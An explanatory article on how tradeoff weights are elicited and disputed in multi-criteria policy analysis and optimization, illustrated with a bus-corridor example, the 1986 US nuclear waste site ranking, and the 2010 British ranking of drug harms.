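# Tradeoff weights in public policy: how they are elicited, contested and defended when AI systems optimize

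## What a tradeoff weight means and when an optimizer needs one

A tradeoff weight is a number that specifies how much of one policy objective a decision maker would give up to gain a given amount of another. Public policies seldom have a single aim. A road scheme saves time but costs money, and a transplant rule affects both how many patients survive and how long the sickest wait. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, described the judgement as deciding how much more of one objective would compensate for getting less of another. Weights are a common way to record such judgements. They are studied in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods for comparing options on several objectives.

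In much of MCDA practice, a group of people chooses among a modest number of options, and if they dislike the top-scoring one, they can review the others and choose one of those instead. A policy optimizer searches a large space of possible policies for those that score best on stated objectives. It may sort through millions of candidates, so it needs a rule for which ones to keep. When each of two candidates is better on a different objective, the facts alone do not determine which to keep.

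### One corridor, two objectives

Suppose a city wants faster buses along one corridor. Its two objectives are a shorter average trip and a lower cost, and its engineers have drawn up four options.

| Option | Average trip (minutes) | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal priority | 60 | 2 |
| Painted bus lanes | 46 | 4 |
| Separate busway | 40 | 7 |
| Road widening | 45 | 12 |

Road widening can be ruled out because the busway is both faster and cheaper. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so the busway dominates road widening. Among the remaining three options, every saving in time costs extra money. These three form the Pareto front, the set of options for which any available gain on one objective means a loss on another. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives an example with two objectives,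 where results of (0,10), (5,5) and (10,0) have no clear winner without additional information.

To choose, the city can put minutes and dollars on a common scale. It first finds the range of each objective, which is the difference between the worst and best levels under consideration. Here the ranges are 20 minutes for the trip and $10 million for the cost. A value function then converts each level into a score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If the city values every minute saved equally, the function is a straight line, and the bus lanes, which save 14 of the possible 20 minutes, score 0.7 on time. If it also values every dollar saved equally, they score 0.8 on cost.

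A straight-line value function assumes that equal increases are equally valuable, which may not be true. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a handbook for civil servants, gives the example of a crisis response centre where going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value out of 100, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. Analysts can find such a curve by repeatedly dividing the range into two parts of equal value. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) shows this with a house buyer facing prices from £120,000 to £220,000. The buyer names a middle price such that a cut from £220,000 to that price is worth as much as a further cut to £120,000. That price scores 50 out of 100, and asking the same question within each part gives the prices that score 25 and 75.

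Software often normalizes objectives with different units, putting them on a common scale by rescaling each one from its lowest figure to its highest without asking anyone. Morton warns that an automatic normalization does not represent anyone's preferences, whereas a value function has to come from asking people. Sometimes the people asked do want the straight-line function that normalization produces. Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, describes a project for two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, that ranked seven categories of low-moisture food by the overall impact of their microbiological hazards. The burden of disease ran from 18.42 lost years of healthy life for seeds to 136.44 for dried protein products. The team used a straight-line function so that patients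 in past outbreaks would count equally. Protein products scored 100, and seeds scored 0 because their burden was the lowest of the seven, even though they had made people ill.

### The additive value model

Once every objective has a score, the standard way to combine them is the additive value model:

V(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is an option, xᵢ is its level on objective i, vᵢ is the value function for that objective, and wᵢ is that objective's weight. The weights sum to 1. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call this the most commonly used model in their field. It is also the simplest kind of scalarization, which means turning several objectives into one number that an algorithm can maximize. With weights of 0.6 on time and 0.4 on cost, the bus lanes get 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74. The busway gets 0.80, road widening 0.45 and signal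 priority 0.40, so the city builds the busway.

Adding scores like this is legitimate only if the value of an improvement on one objective does not depend on how the option performs on the others. With three or more objectives, this condition is called mutual preferential independence, which means that the rate at which someone would trade any two objectives stays the same whatever the level of a third.

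With only two objectives, there is no third to vary, so the theory needs a different test. Morton explains it with the example of a buyer weighing floor space against price. Suppose two amounts of extra space, one in a small house and one in a large house, each just make up for the same price rise. If scores add, the two amounts have equal value, so if one also makes up for a price rise elsewhere on the price scale, the other must too. A buyer who disagrees has preferences that no additive model can represent.

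Such buyers need not be irrational. Morton imagines one who can throw parties in the extra room if the house was cheap, but who has no money left for entertaining after paying a high price, so the room only means more cleaning. Adding scores also fails in health, because a treatment that extends life by no time is worth nothing, however good the patient's health would have been. Giving quality a fixed number of points therefore makes no sense, so health economists multiply length of life by its quality to get the quality-adjusted life year.

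The practical warning sign is that someone asked about one objective answers "it depends" and then names another. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts not to dismiss this reluctance, and suggests revising the list of objectives before trying a more complicated formula. In Morton's example, a buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, and once one is there hardly cares about the other, really has one objective, which is somewhere to exercise.

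### A weight is an exchange rate over a range

The weight of 0.6 on time covers a swing of 20 minutes, so each minute carries 0.03. The weight of 0.4 on cost covers $10 million, so each million carries 0.04. Dividing one by the other gives the price of a minute:

(0.6 ÷ 20) ÷ (0.4 ÷ 10) = 0.75

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, one minute off the average trip is worth $750,000. Morton describes weighting as setting the "exchange rates" between criteria, and this rate is the real policy judgement behind the two weights. A council could argue about it, or compare it with what the city paid for time savings elsewhere. The busway takes six more minutes off the trip than the bus lanes and costs $3 million more. At the city's rate those six minutes are worth $4.5 million, so the busway comes first. With curved value functions, the rate varies from point to point, and the weight fixes only the worth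 of the whole swing.

Suppose the council now removes road widening from the list because nobody wanted it. The most expensive remaining option costs $7 million, and the cost range shrinks to $5 million. If the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, each million dollars now has a weight of 0.08, and a minute is worth only $0.375 million. The busway's six extra minutes are then worth $2.25 million against a cost of $3 million, so the bus lanes move into first place even though nobody on the council has changed their mind about time or money. Keeping the original judgement requires changing the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, which brings the value of a minute back to $0.75 million.

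| Option | $10m cost range, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | $5m cost range, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | $5m cost range, weights 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal priority | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Painted bus lanes | 0.74 | **0.66** | 0.675 |
| Separate busway | **0.80** | 0.60 | **0.75** |
| Road widening | 0.45 | off the list | off the list |

Parnell and Trainor give the general rule that if one objective's range shrinks and the others stay the same, that objective's weight must fall and the rest must rise. An alternative is to fix the ranges at the start, without reference to the options, which the Government Analysis Function calls a global scale. A local scale takes its endpoints from the options being considered. An optimizer that rescales each objective by the best and worst candidates it has found so far is using a local scale, so its exchange rates between objectives will change as the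 search finds new extremes, even though nobody has changed the weights.

"Importance" with no range attached therefore has no definite meaning as a weight. For example, Morton calls the question of whether saving money or saving lives is more important ill-formed, but how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives is a question with an answer. Parnell and Trainor say that importance weights have no mathematical definition. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to its Green Book on appraising public spending, gives the example of choosing a family car. Any parent would call safety vital, but if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it does little to separate them. An outsider would be wrong to read that low weight as indifference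 to safety.

The accepted remedy is swing weighting, which asks people to value the change from the worst to the best level of each feature. In Morton's example, a buyer imagines a house that combines the worst features on the list. It costs £220,000, is far from the centre, lacks character and has only 500 square feet. The buyer ranks the features in the order they would raise them to their best levels, then values each remaining improvement as a fraction of the first. Cutting the price to £120,000 comes first at 1.00, followed by location at 0.85, size at 0.50 and character at 0.30. Experiments suggest that people often neglect the ranges when they set weights, so even a careful question may not produce weights that reflect them.

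Small errors in the weights can change which option ranks first. In a worked example in the Green Book supplement, Option A beats Option C by 85 points to 78.5 when the weights on four criteria are 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent. Changing the weights to 20, 60, 10 and 10 percent puts Option C ahead, 83 to 82.5.

The bus example treats cost as one more objective in the sum. Guidance from the British Government Analysis Function advises against this and recommends analysing costs separately, partly for consistency with cost-benefit analysis. Separating costs has advantages for accounting, but stakeholders must still decide at the end how much extra benefit justifies a given increase in spending. The guidance likens that step to a value function with two criteria and two weights.

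### Missing units and missing answers

Some people object to weighing lives, landscapes and fairness against each other because they consider them incommensurable. The word covers at least two claims, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that philosophers have not settled on one usage. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reserves "incommensurability" for values that lack a common unit of measurement. She uses "incomparability" for the more drastic case in which no positive relation, such as better, worse or equally good, holds between two things.

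Someone can be sure that one option is better than another without knowing by how much, so options can be ranked even when there is no unit for measuring the difference. Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998) make the same distinction for environmental policy in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*. They hold that people can choose rationally among options without reducing every value to money or energy, and they are sceptical of algorithmic solutions to such problems.

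A tradeoff weight records a rate that somebody accepts, for particular ranges, in a particular decision. Such a rate can be set even if minutes and dollars, or deaths and dollars, have no natural common unit, so incommensurability in Chang's sense does not rule out weights. Chang notes that Aristotle, who denied that values share a common unit, still hinted that a stipulated currency might do for "practical purposes". Incomparability would be a worse problem for an optimizer because no rate could then be correct, but philosophers dispute whether it ever occurs.

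### Before, during or after the search

Somebody must supply a rate, but the timing can vary. Researchers sort optimization methods by whether the decision maker expresses preferences before, during or after the search, a division that *An Overview of Techniques for Solving Multiobjective Mathematical Programs* already used in the 1980s.

If the weights are set before the search, the algorithm has a single target, V, and returns one policy. Reymond and colleagues, who work on systems that learn sequences of decisions, such as how to run a hydroelectric dam, note that experts may need many rounds of tuning before the target produces behaviour the decision maker likes. They add that the decision maker never sees the other possible compromises and has to trust the designer to have translated their preferences correctly. Errors in the weights also matter more when the search space is large. Among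 four bus schemes, a slightly wrong price for a minute changes the result only if two schemes have close scores. Among millions of candidates, another policy probably scores almost as well as the best one, so a small error can easily change which is chosen.

Interactive methods collect preferences during the search. The program shows a person a few candidates and uses their reaction to look for better ones. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a language-model interface for this process, describes interaction as especially useful when people do not fully know their preferences beforehand, when there are too many candidates to inspect, or when people learn what is feasible as they go. The person can set a target, such as a 45-minute trip, or choose between two candidates without naming a weight. The choice still gives information about their weights, because anyone who prefers the busway to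 the bus lanes on time and cost alone values a minute at $500,000 or more.

The remaining option is to compute the Pareto front first and let the decision maker choose from it. Reymond and colleagues argue for this because the front does not depend on the decision maker's preferences, so someone who changes their mind can pick another policy without a new search. That is correct once the objectives are chosen, but choosing them is already a value judgement. A front measured in minutes and dollars omits the effect on shopkeepers whose street the busway would close.

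Fronts can also be very large. The number of optimal policies can grow exponentially with the number of objectives, and no minister will read through thousands of them. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) accordingly lists a further family of methods, called pruning, which cut the front down to a small subset before anyone chooses. Some pruning rules favour good total performance and others try to reflect the whole spread of the front. Whoever picks the rule influences which compromises the decision maker ever gets to see. (The method of search can leave gaps too, since a weighted sum cannot reach every point on some fronts.)

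The bus corridor's front has only three options. Moving from signal priority to bus lanes costs $2 million and saves 14 minutes, or about $143,000 a minute. Moving from bus lanes to the busway costs $500,000 a minute. If only time and cost matter and each minute counts the same, a mayor who picks the bus lanes from the chart has valued a minute at between $143,000 and $500,000. The mayor may never have heard of a weight, or may believe the chart made one unnecessary. In a real policy, an elected official, a committee, or an analyst preparing a shortlist late in the process could make this choice. The cases, which run from a nuclear waste study in 1986 to heart transplant policy in 2026, raise the question of whether showing people a front avoids the weighting judgement or moves it to someone else.

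## Choosing US nuclear waste sites in 1986

In 1986 the US Department of Energy used explicit tradeoff weights to compare five places where it might bury the country's high-level nuclear waste. It published the weights and the resulting ranking, then recommended three sites that were not all in the top three.

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them to the President for "characterization", which meant sinking shafts to repository depth and testing the rock. *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) put the cost of characterization at up to $1 billion per site. The five nominees were Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas, Davis Canyon in Utah and Hanford in Washington State.

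The department had tried to rank the sites in December 1984, using three simple scoring methods. The National Academy of Sciences' Board on Radioactive Waste Management called that attempt "unsatisfactory, inadequate, undocumented, and biased", and complained that nobody could tell who had assigned the ratings or the weights. The department then used multiattribute utility analysis, which is related to the additive value model but also accounts for attitudes to risk. Its report (Department of Energy, 1986) set out the judgements behind the ranking and named the people who made them.

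### Who was asked, and about what

Six panels of technical specialists estimated a repository's effects at each site. Four senior managers in the department's civilian waste office supplied the tradeoffs by answering questions from Ralph Keeney, a consultant who later wrote *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*. The managers did not know the panels' formal estimates, and the panels did not know the managers' tradeoffs, so neither group could adjust its numbers to favour a site.

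This separation was incomplete. Damage to scenery, wildlife, historic places and local communities has no natural unit, so the specialists built scales for it and also judged how much each step mattered. They decided, for example, that a major effect on scenery was ten times as bad as a minor one. The tradeoffs themselves came only from managers of the programme that would build the repository, not from the candidate states or affected tribes.

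The analysis used 14 measures for the period before the repository closed. Eight counted deaths, separating workers from the public, the repository from transport, and radiation from other causes. Three covered the environment, one covered social and economic disruption, and two covered cost. For the period after closure, the department compared radioactive releases with federal limits over the first 10,000 years and again over the following 90,000.

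### Finding the point of indifference

Swing weighting asks people to value whole improvements directly. The tradeoff method asks them to compare two imaginary outcomes, and the analyst changes one of them until they no longer prefer either. One of Keeney's comparisons, about deaths in transport accidents, went as follows:

1. Outcome A has 10 worker deaths and no public deaths. Outcome B has 20 public deaths and no worker deaths. The managers preferred A.
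2. Keeney reduced the public deaths in B to 10. The managers still preferred A.
3. At 2.5 public deaths, they were indifferent.

If K is the loss from one death, indifference means that the two outcomes have equal losses:

10 × K(worker) = 2.5 × K(public), so K(public) = 4 × K(worker)

In a second comparison, the managers were willing to spend up to $4 million to prevent one public death, which implies $1 million to prevent a worker's death. They also gave $1 million when Keeney asked about workers separately, so their answers were consistent.

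They valued community disruption in the same way. They judged a repository costing $5.5 billion with no disruption to be as good as one costing $5 billion with the worst disruption on the scale, so avoiding the worst disruption was worth $500 million. They valued avoiding the worst damage to scenery at $100 million, to wildlife at $30 million and to historic places at $20 million.

Keeney also tested whether the losses could be added together. He repeated a comparison between two kinds of worker death with the repository costing $8 billion and then $18 billion, and the answers stayed the same. He also asked the managers to consider a gamble with equal chances of 20 public deaths or none, and they judged it equal to 10 certain deaths. Each death therefore counted the same, however many others there were. These results let the department multiply each impact by its rate and add up the total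 in millions of dollars.

When the managers' rates are converted to weights that sum to 1, the two costs get 0.95 and all eight kinds of death together get less than 0.02. The weights on deaths look callously small because the possible deaths covered a much smaller range in dollar terms than the possible costs. Costs could vary by $19 billion across the scales, whereas the worst case on all eight death measures was 200 deaths, worth $350 million at the managers' rates. The Department of Energy published the rates per death and per dollar, so readers could dispute them.

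### The case for $4 million a life

The department's figure applied to a statistical death, meaning a small added risk spread over many unidentified people. Its report contrasts this with the case of a miner trapped underground. Most people would spend $10 million to rescue him, even if spending the same sum on stronger roof supports would save six unidentified miners over the next decade. The department thought it reasonable to pay less per life when the people at risk were unidentified, as they were in its own decision.

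The department gave two main reasons for the amount. In its guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treated $1,000 as a reasonable price for avoiding one unit of collective radiation dose, which equals $3.6 million per death at the department's assumed cancer risk. The department also argued that highway improvements could save lives for under $1 million each, and most of the expected public deaths were road deaths. The highway argument is weaker, because nothing guaranteed that money saved on the repository would go to roads. Much of it would have stayed with the electricity customers whose bills paid for waste disposal.

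For workers, the department cited wage studies that implied values of $200,000 and $2 million. It justified the lower figure by arguing that workers accept the risk voluntarily and receive some pay for it. To set the four-to-one ratio, the department started with regulations that let workers receive ten times the radiation dose allowed for the public, then reduced ten to four because employers monitor workers' doses and can intervene.

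It responded to the objection that trading lives against money is immoral by arguing that any choice of site makes such a trade, and that the only question is whether to make it openly. This answers the objection to putting a price on lives, but it does not show that four managers were the right people to set that price.

They never set a rate for harm after closure. The department combined its two periods as

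U = k(pre) × U(pre) + k(post) × U(post)

where U is a score on which 100 is very good, and the two weights k sum to 1. The managers did not have to choose the weights, because the department tried every value from 0 to 1. It then translated the weights into deaths. A postclosure weight of 0.5 means accepting 3.8 deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards.

### How far the weights had to move

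The table shows the losses before closure in millions of dollars. (Rounding accounts for a small discrepancy in Hanford's total.)

| Site and rock | Deaths | Environment and community | Costs | Total | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain (tuff) | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 | Yes |
| Richton Dome (salt) | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 | No |
| Deaf Smith (salt) | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 | Yes |
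| Davis Canyon (salt) | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 | No |
| Hanford (basalt) | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 | Yes |

A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to see whether the result changes. It can defend disputed weights, because people have no reason to argue over a weight if every plausible value gives the same ranking. The Department of Energy multiplied its values for lives by 5 and then by 25, which raised the value of a public death to $100 million. It also doubled the value of community disruption and tested different attitudes to risk. None of these changes altered the overall ranking. By the department's figures, the value of a public death would have to reach about $246 million, with the value of a worker death rising in proportion, for Richton Dome to rank above Yucca Mountain.

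The order was this stable because the sites differed by about $5.5 billion in cost and by only $158 million in everything else. The department explained that earlier screening had removed sites likely to do badly on safety or the environment but had not considered cost.

Including the period after closure made little difference under the department's central estimates, because all five sites scored above 99.7 out of 100 for that period. The sites' ranking stayed the same for every postclosure weight up to 0.99, which counts one death after closure as much as about 370 before it.

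Under pessimistic assumptions about leaks, however, Yucca Mountain lost first place once the postclosure weight passed about 0.2, and fell out of the top three above about 0.35. That last weight means accepting about two deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards. The department concluded that only extreme assumptions combined with extreme weights could change the ranking, but a ratio of two to one is not extreme, especially since the department's own siting guidelines gave "primary significance" to the period after closure.

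### Why the Secretary chose a different three

Energy Secretary John Herrington announced on 28 May 1986 that the President had approved Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford. Hanford, which had ranked last, was chosen over Richton Dome, which had ranked second. The Department of Energy gave its reasons in *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986).

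The main reason was that cost had decided the ranking, although the siting guidelines placed cost among the least important considerations. The cost estimates were also preliminary, and much of the spending was decades away. Without costs, the ranking for the period before closure becomes Hanford, Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith, Richton Dome and Davis Canyon, and the first three are the sites the Secretary chose.

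This second ranking is much less stable than the first. Hanford had the most expected deaths of any site and led only because it would do little damage to the environment or to local communities. If lives are valued at slightly more than double the managers' figures, Hanford drops to fourth and the original top three of Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome and Deaf Smith returns. The Department of Energy found that, with costs equal at every site, Richton Dome also replaces Hanford in the top three once the weight on harm after closure exceeds about 0.57. At that weight, one death after closure counts as much as roughly five before it.

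The choice between the two salt sites, Deaf Smith and Richton Dome, was closer. The Department of Energy called them comparable and pointed out that Deaf Smith came out ahead under several combinations of measures. However, each of those combinations included the same $20 million advantage on community disruption, so counting combinations counted that advantage several times.

### Ranking sites and choosing a set

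The other defence was that the department was choosing a portfolio, and that the three best individual sites need not make the best set of three. One reason to characterize several sites is that any of them may prove unsuitable. Suppose each type of rock has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden flaw that rules out every site in it, and that the flaws are independent. Three salt sites would then all fail with probability 0.1. Yucca Mountain and two salt sites would all fail with probability 0.01, and one site in each of the three rocks with probability 0.001. The Act required the Secretary to recommend sites in different geologic media where practicable.

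The analysts had expected this and warned in their report that the top three sites might not be the best combination, because the method scored sites one at a time. The need for different kinds of rock is a good argument for including Hanford, the only basalt site, but it cannot explain the choice of Deaf Smith over Richton Dome. Both are salt, so either would have given the Secretary three kinds of rock.

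After the decision, Keeney (1987) pointed out in *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize* that the department had also never analysed the possible sets of sites. He compared different sets of three and also considered characterizing sites one at a time. This could save a great deal of money if an early site proved good enough, because each additional site cost about $1 billion to study.

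In *A Review of the High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository Siting Analysis*, Gregory and Lichtenstein (1987) thought the utility analysis "well done", although they disputed some of its probabilities, scales and tradeoffs, but they found the logic of the recommendation "weak and unconvincing". *Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology*, a later re-analysis of the impacts before closure, found larger differences between the sites and a result that depended on more than construction cost. The department's own scales and rates may therefore partly explain why cost dominated.

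The National Academy board was more sympathetic to the Secretary's position. After seeing how heavily the ranking would depend on cost, it advised using the method mainly "to illuminate the factors involved in a decision". The recommendation quoted this advice as support.

The political argument also went beyond the ranking. Two days after the announcement, the trade newsletter The Radioactive Exchange published reaction from the states and Congress. Its article *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) warned that the department's decision to drop its sites for a second repository endangered the entire programme. In 1987 Congress amended the Act to limit characterization to Yucca Mountain, which made the comparison of five sites moot.

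### What the published weights made it possible to check

Because the department had published its rates, anyone could work out what the Secretary's choice of Deaf Smith over Richton Dome implied. Deaf Smith would cost $650 million more, and at the managers' rates its advantage on everything else was worth about $10 million. Preferring it made sense only if a dollar of cost counted for less than two cents.

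The Department of Energy's partial answer was that it was choosing sites to study, and that studying them would cost about the same everywhere. But the deaths and disruption would also occur only at the site it eventually built, so this reason reduces both sides of the comparison equally. Uncertainty about costs and the long delay before some of the spending justify giving the $650 million less weight, but not obviously sixty times less.

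Explicit weights therefore made the override easy to find and criticise, which the unattributed weights of 1984 would not have done. But the Secretary did not have to say how much a dollar of cost should count instead. The department had also published partial rankings that left out costs or included only some harms, and he could defend his choice by citing those that supported it. A stricter rule would have required him to state his own weights and rerun the ranking.

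## Ranking the harms of drugs in Britain in 2010

In June 2010 a panel of British drug experts scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm, weighted the harms and added up the results. Alcohol came first, ahead of heroin and crack cocaine. The panel was independent of government, whereas the managers who set the tradeoffs for the nuclear waste sites worked for the official who would make the decision. Nutt, King and Phillips (2010) published the ranking in the medical journal The Lancet as *Drug harms in the UK*.

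David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, advised the government on drugs until it dismissed him in 2009. He then founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, whose members formed the panel together with two outside specialists in legal highs. His earlier ranking, published in 2007, averaged experts' ratings on nine harms. Critics questioned the choice of harms and complained that all nine counted equally, and the 2010 study was meant to answer them.

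### Sixteen harms on one scale

Nine of the 16 criteria covered harm to the user, such as death, dependence and loss of a job or relationship. The other seven covered harm to others, including injury, crime, family breakdown and economic cost. On each criterion the panel gave 100 to the most harmful of the 20 drugs and scored the others in proportion, with zero meaning no harm. The table shows five of the weighted results.

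| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |
| Methamphetamine | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Tobacco | 17 | 9 | 26 |

Powder cocaine scored 27, amphetamine 23, cannabis 20 and GHB, a sedative some people take at parties, 19. The remaining eleven drugs, including ketamine, ecstasy and LSD, scored 15 or less. These totals had almost no correlation (0.04) with the drugs' legal classification in Britain.

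### How the panel set its weights

The panel used swing weighting. Morton's house buyer started from the worst level of every feature, but the panel's scales measured harm, so the panel started from no harm. For each criterion, it asked how big the step was from no harm to the harm done by the worst drug, and how much the panel cared about that step.

The panel began with small groups of related harms. Among the four physical harms to users, it gave 100 to the swing it judged largest, drug-related mortality, which covers deaths from causes such as road accidents, lung cancer and suicide. It gave 80 to drug-specific mortality, the danger of a fatal dose. To show the arithmetic on three criteria, this example assumes the panel then gave 60 to drug-specific damage, such as cirrhosis. The scores in the fourth column are for an imaginary drug.

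| Criterion | Rating of the swing | Weight | Drug's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-related mortality | 100 | 100 ÷ 240 = 0.417 | 50 | 20.8 |
| Drug-specific mortality | 80 | 80 ÷ 240 = 0.333 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Drug-specific damage | 60 (assumed) | 60 ÷ 240 = 0.250 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Total | 240 | 1.000 | | 59.2 |

With 16 criteria, the panel also had to compare the top swing in each group with the top swings in the others before the division. If the top physical harm to users had mattered half as much as the largest swing overall, its group's ratings would have fallen to 50, 40 and 30, with their ratios unchanged. The software then divided every rating by the grand total, which gave harms to users 46 percent of the weight and harms to others 54 percent.

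As in the bus example, the weights depend on the list of options, because the worst drug on each criterion sets the top of that scale. A later American panel added fentanyl, which scored 100 on drug-specific mortality. Adding such a lethal drug to the British list would lower heroin's score on that criterion below 100, so the criterion would need a higher weight.

### The decision conference

The panel did all its scoring and weighting in one day at a decision conference, a meeting in which a facilitator leads a group through building a model while software shows the results as they go. The facilitator is supposed to be neutral about the outcome, make sure everyone is heard and protect minority views. Nutt and colleagues reported that panel members often changed their scores after hearing about each other's experience.

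Lawrence Phillips, the decision analyst among the three authors, had also co-written the British government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis*, first published in 2000 and amended in 2009. The manual describes how a group can agree on a weight. Each person privately writes down a rating for a swing, and then everyone reveals their ratings at once. Those with the highest and lowest ratings explain their reasons, and the group discusses them. A smaller group then decides the final number. This is usually the decision maker, their representative, or senior participants who can take a broad view.

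According to the manual, some people should have the last word because these judgements are the responsibility of whoever is accountable for the decision. The drug panel had no such decision maker, since none of its members was accountable for drug law.

Phillips and his co-authors also cited research in which facilitated groups made better judgements than individuals. That is a good reason to score a drug's lethality in a group, because lethality is a matter of fact. Nutt and colleagues could check some of those scores. For five drugs, the panel's lethality scores had a correlation of at least 0.98 with death statistics, and for 12 drugs they had a correlation of 0.66 with a measure based on the ratio of a lethal dose to a usual one. No statistics could similarly show that drug-specific mortality deserved a weight of 80 rather than 50.

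### Two kinds of harm in one total

The most detailed criticism came from the US-based policy researchers Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*. They pointed out that the panel had scored harm to users per person, but most harms to others across the whole population. The combined score therefore measures neither a drug's danger to each user nor its total harm to the country.

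Their example was tobacco and GHB. Before weighting, both drugs scored 37 for harm to users, while tobacco scored 17 for harm to others and GHB scored 2:

Tobacco: 0.46 × 37 + 0.54 × 17 ≈ 26

GHB: 0.46 × 37 + 0.54 × 2 ≈ 18

(The published total for GHB is 19, presumably because of rounding.) On these figures tobacco does roughly a third more harm than GHB. But the totals don't take into account how many users each drug harms. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and 50,000 GHB users, so if the two drugs are equally bad for each user, tobacco does 170 times as much harm to users as a whole.

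A critique published by the Transnational Institute noted, on the other hand, that alcohol, the most widely used drug, had come first. The two complaints are compatible because the number of users affects the part of the score in which alcohol did worst, but not the part in which tobacco and GHB tied.

Alcohol's first place is fairly secure against changes in the weights. On the published part scores, crack would overtake it only if harms to users had about 70 percent of the weight instead of 46. But changing the weights only alters the proportions in which harms to users and harms to others are combined. It does not correct for scoring them on different bases. The remedy would be to score both per user or both for the whole country.

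Caulkins and colleagues also objected to adding the scores at all. They argued that a substance that caused dependence but no other harm would be like water, and a very dangerous substance with no appeal would be like arsenic. Neither is much of a drug problem. A drug becomes a problem when people keep taking it even though it harms them, so the importance of dependence varies with the other harms. This violates mutual preferential independence, which an additive value model requires. A formula that multiplied dependence by the harms to users would handle this better, though the critics conceded that such models are harder to elicit and explain.

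### Harms that come from the law

Some of the harms on the list are partly effects of drug law. The panel's definition of "loss of tangibles" included a criminal record and imprisonment, and its definition of economic cost included police, prisons and customs. A drug can therefore score worse because it is illegal, which makes the score a poor argument for keeping it illegal. Caulkins and colleagues gave another example, methamphetamine, which damages the environment when people make it in crude laboratories. That damage would end if production were legal.

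The critics concluded that governments should compare policies instead of drugs. If a genie offered to remove all the harm done by one substance, they wrote, alcohol might be the right choice. But a ban on alcohol would leave some of that harm in place and create new harm, such as the gang violence in America in the 1920s. So someone can accept the whole ranking and still oppose prohibition. Governments also cannot classify each drug separately, because any cut-off score between 27 and 54 would ban crack and permit powder cocaine, although one is easily made from the other.

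This criticism is the most damaging for anyone who wants to use the ranking to set policy. A policy optimizer can choose between two laws only if its objective has a different value under each. The 2010 scores describe the drugs' harms under the laws Britain already had, so they don't estimate how a different law would change those harms.

Caulkins and colleagues proposed publishing a "harm matrix", with a column for each type of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one under the present law and one under a proposed law. The matrix would not combine the harms into a total. A minister could see from it that heroin kills many people by overdose but does little damage to the organs, while smoking rarely kills by overdose but causes hundreds of thousands of deaths over time. The minister would then weigh these harms with better information than a single score gives. Like a Pareto front,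 the matrix leaves the tradeoff to its reader, though it does not remove options that are worse on every count.

### Experts' values and Nutt's reply

Caulkins and colleagues emphasised that the panel's choice of 80 for drug-specific mortality was a statement about value, not about numbers of deaths. They argued that the public cannot simply delegate such judgements to scientists, whose values may differ from the electorate's. Leaving out benefits was another value judgement. Alcohol is legal partly because people enjoy it, but the ranking gave no credit for enjoyment of any drug. Rolles and Measham published a further critique in the same year, *Questioning the method and utility of ranking drug harms in drug policy* (2011).

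Nutt replied that the model was imperfect but "good enough to be useful", as Medical Xpress (2011) reported. He also argued that every decision to classify a drug already reduces its harms to a single point on a scale, so politicians are used to such estimates.

He was right that a government has to put each drug in one class or none, so its officials must combine the harms somehow. An explicit weight is easier to dispute than an unstated one, as the nuclear waste case showed. The Lancet paper was also open about the role of values. It separated the size of a harm from how much that harm matters, and warned that weights suited to one context might not suit another. But the reply does not address the mixing of individual and total harm, or the effects of the law, and a minister choosing a class still needs to know what would happen under each one.

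### When other panels agree

*European rating of drug harms*, published in 2015, repeated the exercise with experts from across the European Union. Alcohol scored 72, heroin 55 and crack 50, almost the same as in Britain, and no other drug scored above 38. The experts chose weights meant to apply on average across the EU, although no government makes drug law for that average. The study concluded that its results supported the earlier national rankings.

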